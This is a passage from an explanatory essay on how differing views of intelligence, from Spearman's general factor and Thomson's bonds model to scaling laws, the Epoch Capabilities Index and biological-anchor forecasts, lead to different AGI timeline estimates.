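# Competing Conceptions of Intelligence Behind AGI Timeline Estimates

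## How a view of intelligence enters an AGI forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of mental work. The term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A timeline estimate is a date, or a set of probabilities over dates, for when AGI will arrive. Published estimates range from roughly now to the next century. Forecasters disagree partly about facts, such as how fast computing power will grow, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from definitions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Those definitions reflect different ideas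 of what intelligence is. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, finds that many AI practitioners see intelligence very differently from the people who study human and animal minds, and that this difference matters for predicting where the technology will go.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of how AI handles unfamiliar problems, tried the model on its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the player in small game worlds without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and steps during a test) and 99.9% with a harness that lets it keep its private reasoning from one request to the next. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human player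 on 96% of levels.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now". He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. Seven weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, or roughly 2028 or 2029 by Kanchwala's estimate in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Both men had the same public scores available. Others accept the scores but still don't call the result AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the large AI companies, called the ARC result impressive but no proof of AGI (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*), and ARC Prize takes the same position on its own test.

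Forecasters can disagree about when AGI will arrive without any of them having a fact wrong, because they define it differently. Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Brockman has a looser standard, a system that learns from its user and adapts to what the user needs. He regards how it does so as a detail, and notes on a scratchpad would be fine. A machine could meet Brockman's standard years before it met Hassabis's.

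### How today's systems get their abilities

Astra is a language model, a program that learns to predict text and, through that, to answer questions, write code and operate software. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of learning, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

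Reasoning at the time of use is different, because the model no longer changes. It works through intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often give a better answer. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. (It scored 35.2% at the setting "none", so the relation is not a smooth one.)

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. ARC-AGI-3 is one of hundreds, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

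### Distance and rate

Put crudely, a forecast is a division:

time remaining = distance remaining / rate

A forecaster's view of intelligence affects how they measure progress, and so the unit for both the distance to AGI and the rate of progress. It also affects what they count as AGI, and therefore the distance. Finally, it affects the rate they expect, because that rate depends heavily on whether improving one ability also improves others.

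The choice of measure alone can greatly change how advanced a model appears, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two composite scores for the model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, Astra ranked first with 169 points, ahead of 267 other models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that uses a different mix of tasks, gave Astra 61 points, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8%.

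A naive forecast that treats a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score as AGI would put it about two-thirds of a model generation away, since the step from Sol to Astra gained 54.9 points and left 37.3 to go at the same pace. The same method gives no date when applied to the Artificial Analysis index, on which Astra did not improve over Sol. Neither calculation is a serious forecast, and ARC Prize had warned in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Still, people do update in this way. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, judged progress to be twice as fast as he had foreseen and moved his AGI forecast earlier. Astra's release gave forecasters who followed only the Artificial Analysis index no reason to change theirs.

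A definition of AGI has to specify both how well a machine must perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes range, so he considers those early models AGI already. OpenAI's charter sets the required level of performance much higher, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

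The range of tasks that AGI is expected to cover has also changed, and it once included physical chores. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped these when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Scientific American presents this as a change in usage, but in a forecast it brings AGI closer without any improvement in machines.

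Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a profile of human-like abilities and under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the result was undecided because there was not enough evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, because one person did all the scoring and the systems have changed since. There is stronger support for the broader point that these definitions measure different quantities and that more test results will not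 make them converge.

Aguilera Briones also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey long predates the current models, so neither year is a good guide to the present. The 69-year gap between the two dates is interesting because the events sound nearly identical. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which jobs would remain beyond them. So part of the gap probably reflects how respondents reacted to the wording rather than a considered view of intelligence.

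The remaining disagreement, over the rate, is less about words. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from April 2026, Brockman said that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that they would reach AGI. Agüera y Arcas argues for something similar, on the grounds that predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language also gains a broad capacity. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and are poor long-term planners for related reasons. If this holds for AI, improving one ability may not improve others, and may even weaken them.

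A made-up example gives a sense of the stakes. Let AGI require six abilities, each ten points short, and let a laboratory work on one at a time, gaining ten points a year. Call *s* the share of each gain that carries over to the abilities still waiting (researchers call such carry-over transfer). The first ability takes a year. By then the others have shrunk to a fraction 1 − *s* of their original gap, so the second takes 1 − *s* years, the third (1 − *s*)² years, and so on. The total comes to:

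- 6 years with no carry-over
- about 4.7 years if a tenth carries over
- about 2 years if half does
- 1 year if everything does

All four forecasters in this example agree on the starting point, the finish line and the pace of work, and differ only about *s*. Real cases are more complicated, and *s* may differ between kinds of task. Skill at tidy, checkable tasks may carry over well to other tidy tasks but badly to ordinary work, which involves staff, suppliers and paperwork. The podcaster Rob Wiblin counts the nature of this gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting (Wiblin).

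### What it means for scores to rise together

The obvious evidence for a large *s* is that systems good at one test tend to be good at others. Correlation, the usual measure of this tendency, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. At 0.7, a test-taker who is above average on one test is usually above average on the other, with plenty of exceptions. When people take a variety of mental tests, the scores on all of them correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The single dimension that best summarises it is the general factor, or *g*.

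One common way of finding such a dimension is to compute the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests that captures as much as possible of the spread in the scores. (Psychologists often use factor analysis, a close relative.) Take three tests, each pair correlating at 0.7. Rescale every test so that its variance, the standard measure of spread, equals 1. The three then hold 3 units of variance between them. Because the tests are on an equal footing, the best combination weights them equally, and its variance works out as 1 for a test's own spread plus 0.7 for each of the two others it moves with:

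(1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4 / 3 = 80%

One number per test-taker preserves 80% of the variance in three tests. If the tests were unrelated, the score on any one of them would preserve 33%.

The 80 per cent figure summarises the scores but does not identify their cause. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews a long-running criticism of research on *g*, that a common cause is only one possible explanation of such a pattern and other causal arrangements would produce the same numbers. It extends the warning to attempts to find a *g* in AI systems. Suppose the three test-takers' scores belong to AI models from rich and poor laboratories. One underlying ability might raise all three scores, or the rich laboratories might have paid three separate teams to work on three separate skills. The correlations could be 0.7 either way. The difference matters greatly for a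 forecast, because the next advance would improve all three skills together in the first case, whereas each skill would need separate funding in the second. As the paper points out, *g* can also be treated as mere shorthand for the correlations, but then it gives no grounds for expecting the pattern to continue.

### Four views, and what they leave open

On the general-ability view, one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks and grows with scale (the computation, data and model size behind a system). On the separate-skills view, intelligence is many distinct abilities, and someone has to build each of them. On the adaptation view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. On the physical-world view, intelligence depends on perceiving, predicting and acting in the physical world.

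A forecast divides the remaining distance to AGI by the rate of progress, and views of intelligence differ in which part of this calculation they affect. The general-ability view mainly determines the rate. It also makes a composite score such as Epoch AI's a sensible measure, but it leaves open which score would count as AGI. The separate-skills view defines AGI as a list of skills, and it lowers the rate because little progress carries over from one skill to another. The adaptation view changes the unit of measurement, so high scores on familiar tasks count for little and both distance and rate need to be measured again. The physical-world view adds to the distance and ties the rate to progress in machines that see and move, which may be faster or slower than progress with text.

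Some people combine the separate-skills and general-ability views. Someone might define AGI by a complete list of human abilities, as the separate-skills view does, but take the rate of progress from the general-ability view and expect scale to produce most of those abilities at once. Hassabis's demanding definition and short timeline would fit this combination, though he may have other reasons for holding both.

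A view of intelligence also doesn't produce a date by itself. In the example of the six abilities, a laboratory with six teams working in parallel would finish in one year even if work on one ability didn't help with the others. Someone who firmly believes that skills are separate could therefore still forecast a very short timeline because of the industry's budgets. In April 2026, Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and by October his estimate was two to three years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and the outlet links the later change partly to progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. He could revise his date based on such facts about resources and results without changing his mind about what intelligence is.

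Forecasts that give the same number of years can also mislead. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said two to three years, but for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Kanchwala notes that the definitions differ. Amodei also made his forecast 21 months earlier, so his range ends earlier.

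## The view that intelligence is one general ability that grows with scale

The idea of a single general ability entered psychology through tests on English schoolchildren. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' rankings in school subjects with their skill at music and at telling musical tones apart. In the main table, from a boys' preparatory school, every pair of abilities correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, English and music at 0.51, and music and pitch discrimination, the weakest pair, at 0.40. The abilities also kept nearly the same order throughout, with classics having the highest correlation with almost everything else and music one of the lowest.

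A single shared factor would produce this kind of order. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their separate correlations with the factor. Tests that correlate with it at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 correlate with one another at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the first always has the strongest correlations with the others. Spearman inferred that all the subjects drew on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", though in very different amounts. He estimated that it made up 99% of what the classics ranking measured, 49% for music and 19% for judging weights.

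Spearman's boldest claim relied on a correction for measurement errors, which make correlations look weaker than they are. At a village school, gradings of the children's intelligence correlated with tests of their senses at 0.38. The gradings correlated among themselves at 0.55 and the sense tests at 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1, so Spearman concluded that the gradings and the sense tests shared a single common factor. He checked the method by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The raw correlation between their hits was 0.52, and the correction raised it to 1.00, the correct value. But his chief result rests on only 22 children, and some of his corrected figures were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

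The positive correlations have held up better than the claim of identity. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), a centenary review, reports that psychologists broadly agreed that mental abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. More specific abilities are below it and improve predictions about people's lives.

### What *g* measures

The letter *g* can mean a statistical summary of the correlations or a real property of the brain that makes a person better at everything. Spearman's figures establish *g* in the first sense and are compatible with the second. He left the nature of the common function outside the scope of his article, and his phrase "or group of Functions" allows for more than one.

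Statistical *g* also depends entirely on differences between people. It describes how they rank against one another, not a part of any one mind. If every child in a school recognised faces equally well, their scores would not vary, so this remarkable ability would not correlate with anything or contribute to *g*. Similarly, *g* would look the same if every pupil gained ten points on every test, even though all of them could now do more.

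Correlations between test scores can't reveal an ability that every current model lacks, just as they can't reveal one that every pupil has. If no model could learn lastingly from experience after its release, the scores would correlate just as strongly whether that was a minor gap or the main obstacle to AGI. So people who hold the general-ability view about machines need a further argument, and they take it from the history of AI.

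### From general methods to a general ability

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler methods using far more computation then overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had wanted a machine to use human knowledge of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, and he names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to keep improving however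 much computation becomes available.

The evidence in Sutton's essay is about general *methods*, which isn't enough to establish that intelligence is one general ability. The chess program couldn't play Go, and neither could a speech recogniser. The same methods might have kept producing narrow systems indefinitely. Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is consistent with the view that intelligence is many separate skills.

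Language models supplied the missing step. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI plotted how well such models predicted text against the resources that went into training them. The horizontal axis showed computation (other charts used model size or the amount of text). The vertical axis showed the loss, a measure of error that is high when the model has given a low probability to the word that actually comes next. With both axes marked in powers of ten, the points lay close to a straight line over more than seven orders of magnitude. A straight line on such axes means a power law:

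loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. These gains are very small for the computation required, but they are predictable, so a laboratory could estimate what a run a hundred times larger would achieve before paying for it.

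On this view, a lower loss should bring broad skill because, as Agüera y Arcas argues, predicting words well takes knowledge of much else. To predict what follows "37 × 43 =", for example, it helps to know how to multiply. People have written down traces of nearly every kind of mental work, so training that reduces this one measure of error tends to improve all of these skills together. In 2020, a single model, GPT-3, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, whereas researchers had usually trained a separate system for each task.

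This argument has a gap because loss is an average over all text, and common words dominate it. A model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at ordinary prose while still lacking a rare skill, and the curve doesn't predict which skills will appear when. The early curves are also outdated. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they were using. The team also added a minimum loss to the formula, since some of any text is unpredictable. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the 2020 curves don't cover.

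The expectation that one system would replace many specialised ones has held up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. In testing before release, that model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Although a believer in separate skills can answer that one model may contain many skills, each with its own training, the general-ability view led people to expect this wide range.

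The argument also depends on the inputs continuing to grow. Google DeepMind commissioned a study that extended the trends in computation, electrical power and data to 2030. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the study concluded that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure a broad capability that is useful across many tasks, which is why Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

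The construction starts from a large and incomplete table of results, with AI models down one side and benchmarks along the other. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them. Each model *m* gets one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1:

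expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 extra points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

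Epoch AI then estimates all the unknowns together, looking for values that fit the whole table. This is circular but harmless: a model's estimated capability depends on how hard its benchmarks are, and their estimated difficulty depends on how capable the models that do badly on them are. Two models with no tests in common can still get comparable scores because other models' overlapping tests link them.

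The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and rescales all other scores to match. Zero therefore has no meaning, there is no top score, and 150 doesn't stand for any human level. Differences between scores are meaningful, however, and when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

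The curve also shows why one benchmark isn't enough to compare models. By the formula, a model with a capability of 161 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and a model at 169 about 99%, so the eight-point difference in capability barely affects the score. On WeirdML the same two models should score about 78% and 87%, and harder tests would separate them further.

This method's equation gives each model one *C*, so the fit always returns one number per model, whether or not a single ability underlies the scores. Testing for a single ability requires factor analysis of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. It also publishes separate indexes for areas such as mathematics, where a model with a general score of 155 might perform at the level expected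 of a model at 160.

### Scores and trend

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The rate for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. The trend line, which uses data up to 1 September 2026, gave a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. This could be the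 start of another acceleration or a single lucky release.

The exact rates depend on where one splits the data. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. In both analyses, the pace of progress roughly doubled. Growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

The acceleration is a little hard to explain if progress comes from size alone, since it came with a change of method. It fits Sutton's version better, because long reasoning is another way of turning computation into results, and he had named search, alongside learning, as a method that scales with computation.

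### Intelligence as a quantity of computation

If ability grows with computation, a forecaster can estimate how much computation human-level ability would require and when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The forecast was called "biological anchors" because it drew its quantities from biology.

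The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years) to become a skilled adult, then learning to be one takes:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated the computation in all the nervous systems of evolutionary history, at around 10^41. For her main anchors, which lay between the two, she assumed a neural network of roughly brain-like size and estimated how much training it would need, which depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. She weighted each anchor, then projected how much computation a developer could buy each year, based on hardware prices, willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms. The estimated date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and her median was about 2050.

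The method is admirably explicit, but its anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each one. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine would use computation so differently from a brain that biological totals are of little use in predicting the date. There is some evidence for this at the low end of the range, since OpenAI used more than 10^24 operations to train GPT-4, by outside estimates, and GPT-4 was not transformative.

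In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. One reason was that she now set a lower bar, AI that could automate much of AI research. Another was that shorter training looked more plausible. The assumption of hers that has held up least well is that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold, while a sixfold yearly gain cuts it some 47,000-fold. The sixfold figure may not hold for that long, or for abilities that benchmarks miss. Even so, a discrepancy this large makes the original date much earlier.

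### One core ability that present models lack

Some people firmly believe in a single general ability but don't think language models have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for decades that humans have a general capacity that other animals mostly lack. Bees build hives and beavers build dams using specialised abilities, but people can learn to build both, and they can go to the Moon, which evolution never prepared them to do. The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed how much such a capacity explains. Yudkowsky expects AI to become very powerful once it has this capacity, but has generally declined to say when.

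Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposes a more definite version of this idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that would be the basis of a new kind of AI. He cites the human cortex as proof that such an algorithm can exist, because he considers it a more or less uniform learning system that handles vision, language, movement and scientific invention. The instructions for building it fit in a rather small genome. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming and rockets.

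Byrnes illustrates the difference with the example of running a restaurant. He thinks people who expect language models to become AGI will tend to picture a project that gathers emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or builds a simulated restaurant for training. No human owner learned the trade that way, and he expects that a system with the core algorithm would work it out on the job.

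Byrnes also holds that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits what they can do. This claim looks weaker than it did in 2025. The solutions to the black-hole problems weren't in anyone's text, and, as one of his readers pointed out at the time, reinforcement learning lets a model improve wherever a computer can check the answer. Those results don't show that an AI can do the other thing he said was missing, which is to found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year without help.

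On this variant, there is little visible progress toward AGI for a long and unknown period, then a sudden jump. Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, superintelligence will be 0 to 30 person-years of research away, compared with millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. The date therefore depends almost entirely on when someone has the idea for the new system. One reader of the essay saw this as a relief, arguing that the success of language models was the only reason to expect AGI soon and that neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm.

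Another reader replied that the computation of a human lifetime now costs only about $200,000, so many more people can experiment at that scale. The reader doubted, however, that such reasons alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. If the yearly chance is constant, a 25% chance within ten years becomes 50% after about 24 years. Belief in a single ability is thus compatible with a median around the middle of the century. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate over whether current systems can originate ideas, one participant admits that their median is either decades or single-digit years, depending on whom they have talked to most recently.

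Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the delay may be shorter than it looks. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. The computers now exist, so a laboratory could put enormous resources into a new idea in 2030 almost at once. The essay adds that new paradigms have usually been useful when an old one stopped improving with scale, which language models haven't done.

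### What counts as progress

People who think present models already have the general ability count a higher composite score, cheaper computation, or a better algorithm as progress. They treat a strange mistake or a bad result on one benchmark as mostly noise around the trend, which the next model will probably remove. This approach has served forecasters well, since later models have overcome many supposed limits of language models. It works badly for a weakness that all models share, because the composite score measures how models differ.

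*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that score highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard it expects of an employee. On the general-ability view, the models fall short only because their ECI scores are not yet high enough. If so, results on such work should improve steadily as ECI scores rise, and a long run of record scores without that improvement would count against the view.

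Byrnes expects AGI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. He would therefore infer little about its arrival date from another ten-point gain on the ECI, but a lot from a small program that learned an unfamiliar job the way a person does.

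## The view that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities

Spearman's correlations persuaded many psychologists that one general ability lay behind every mental test. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, reached a different conclusion from the same kind of data. Factor analysis can estimate how many dimensions a set of scores needs, but it does not determine where to put the axes, just as the grid on a map can be rotated without moving the towns. One placement gives a large general factor that contributes to every test. Thurstone rotated the axes until each test depended on as few of them as possible, which gave about seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

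Thurstone's primary abilities were still somewhat correlated. People who were good with numbers, for example, tended to be fairly good with words. A higher-level general factor could summarize these correlations, and Thurstone came to accept one. Anyone who rejected a general ability therefore had to explain why separate abilities correlated at all.

### Correlations without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson already had an explanation. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) generated artificial test scores by throwing dice. Some dice counted toward a single test and others toward a group of tests, but none counted toward all of them. The scores still showed the orderly pattern that Spearman had taken as the sign of a general factor. Thomson concluded that Spearman's data were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability.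 He pictured the mind as a large pool of small elements, which he called bonds, with each test drawing on a sample of them.

Suppose that people have 100 independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and that a test score is the sum of 50 abilities drawn at random. An ability in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so two tests share 25 on average. The shared abilities are the only reason for the scores to move together:

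correlation = shared abilities / √(abilities in test 1 × abilities in test 2) = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap varies by chance but is usually between 20 and 30 abilities, so most correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6. In a set of ten such tests with an average correlation of 0.5, the first principal component would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variance. For real human test scores, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

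Thomson's model also reproduces the ordering that impressed Spearman. Tests that draw on 81, 64 and 25 of the 100 abilities correlate with one another on average at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, exactly as three tests would if they correlated with a single common factor at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The figures match because, in the formula for the correlation between two tests, the square root of the share of abilities each test uses replaces its correlation with a general factor. On this account, classics was the most "general" subject at Spearman's school because it used the most abilities.

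*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of the bonds model with Spearman's and finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) considers Thomson's model merely a restatement of Spearman's from another starting point, and notes that Thomson himself said it was not meant to describe the physical workings of the mind. Tredoux has a point, since a person with a high total across the 100 abilities will do well on nearly any test, and that total could be called general intelligence.

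For a forecaster, however, the two models differ in how an improvement affects test scores. A gain in a single common factor would raise scores on every test. In Thomson's model, improving one ability by a full standard deviation raises scores on only half the tests, each by 1/√50, or 0.14, of a standard deviation. A laboratory that wanted a large gain on every test would therefore have to improve most of the abilities.

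The bonds model has trouble explaining some human data. If tests correlate because they draw on overlapping bonds, the most similar tests should correlate most, but critics point out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one narrow skill and spare the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that the findings behind these criticisms are robust, in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. Conway and colleagues stress a more basic weakness, which is that Thomson never said what the bonds were.

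### Abilities that help or limit one another

Abilities might also correlate because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. This is the idea of the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues adapted from equations for animal populations that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

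Here xᵢ is the present level of ability *i*, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability *j*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation reduces to:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2, and their limits are uncorrelated and equally variable across people, the adult abilities correlate at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.38, even though the model includes no general ability. If every ability helps every other equally, the correlations have exactly the pattern that a single factor with equal influence on all tests would produce.

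Under mutualism, gains in one ability help others grow, so each ability need not be built from nothing. In the two-ability example, anything that raises the first ability raises the second by a fifth as much. If that figure applied to the six abilities of the earlier example, where a laboratory closes one gap at a time, the work would take about 3.7 years instead of six. However, the model describes growing children, and AI training may or may not behave the same way. Van der Maas and colleagues think that even in children, transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. They consider it a strength of the model that weak and patchy links are enough to make all the test scores correlate.

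Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, specifies the mental processes that Thomson left undefined. In this theory, each test item requires several processes. Some belong to one area, such as spatial or verbal thinking, and others belong to executive attention, which includes keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is necessary for every item, but so many tests require executive processes that their scores correlate.

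The theory also holds that a strong process can make up for a weak one in the same area, but not in a different area. If a person has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the executive part, the chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. Weak executive attention would limit scores on many kinds of test, and improving it would raise those scores together. Someone who believes in separate abilities can therefore expect a sudden, broad advance if one of the missing abilities is a shared bottleneck.

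### A hierarchy with room for both

The hierarchy that most psychologists accept, with general intelligence at the top, is a compromise between the two camps. Its best-known version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction or spatial scanning. These group into broad abilities just below general intelligence, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed. Conway and colleagues consider CHC an excellent description of how test scores vary together, but not a psychological theory, because it doesn't explain mental processes.

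The separate-skills view therefore comes in degrees. One person might accept the whole hierarchy and treat the general factor as the important part, while another treats it as a by-product of the level below. The broad abilities change differently with age. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19 and then declines, whereas acquired knowledge holds steady or grows well into old age. This counts against the idea that a single ability explains nearly all of intelligence, but it is compatible with a general ability alongside others.

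### Many tools or one insight

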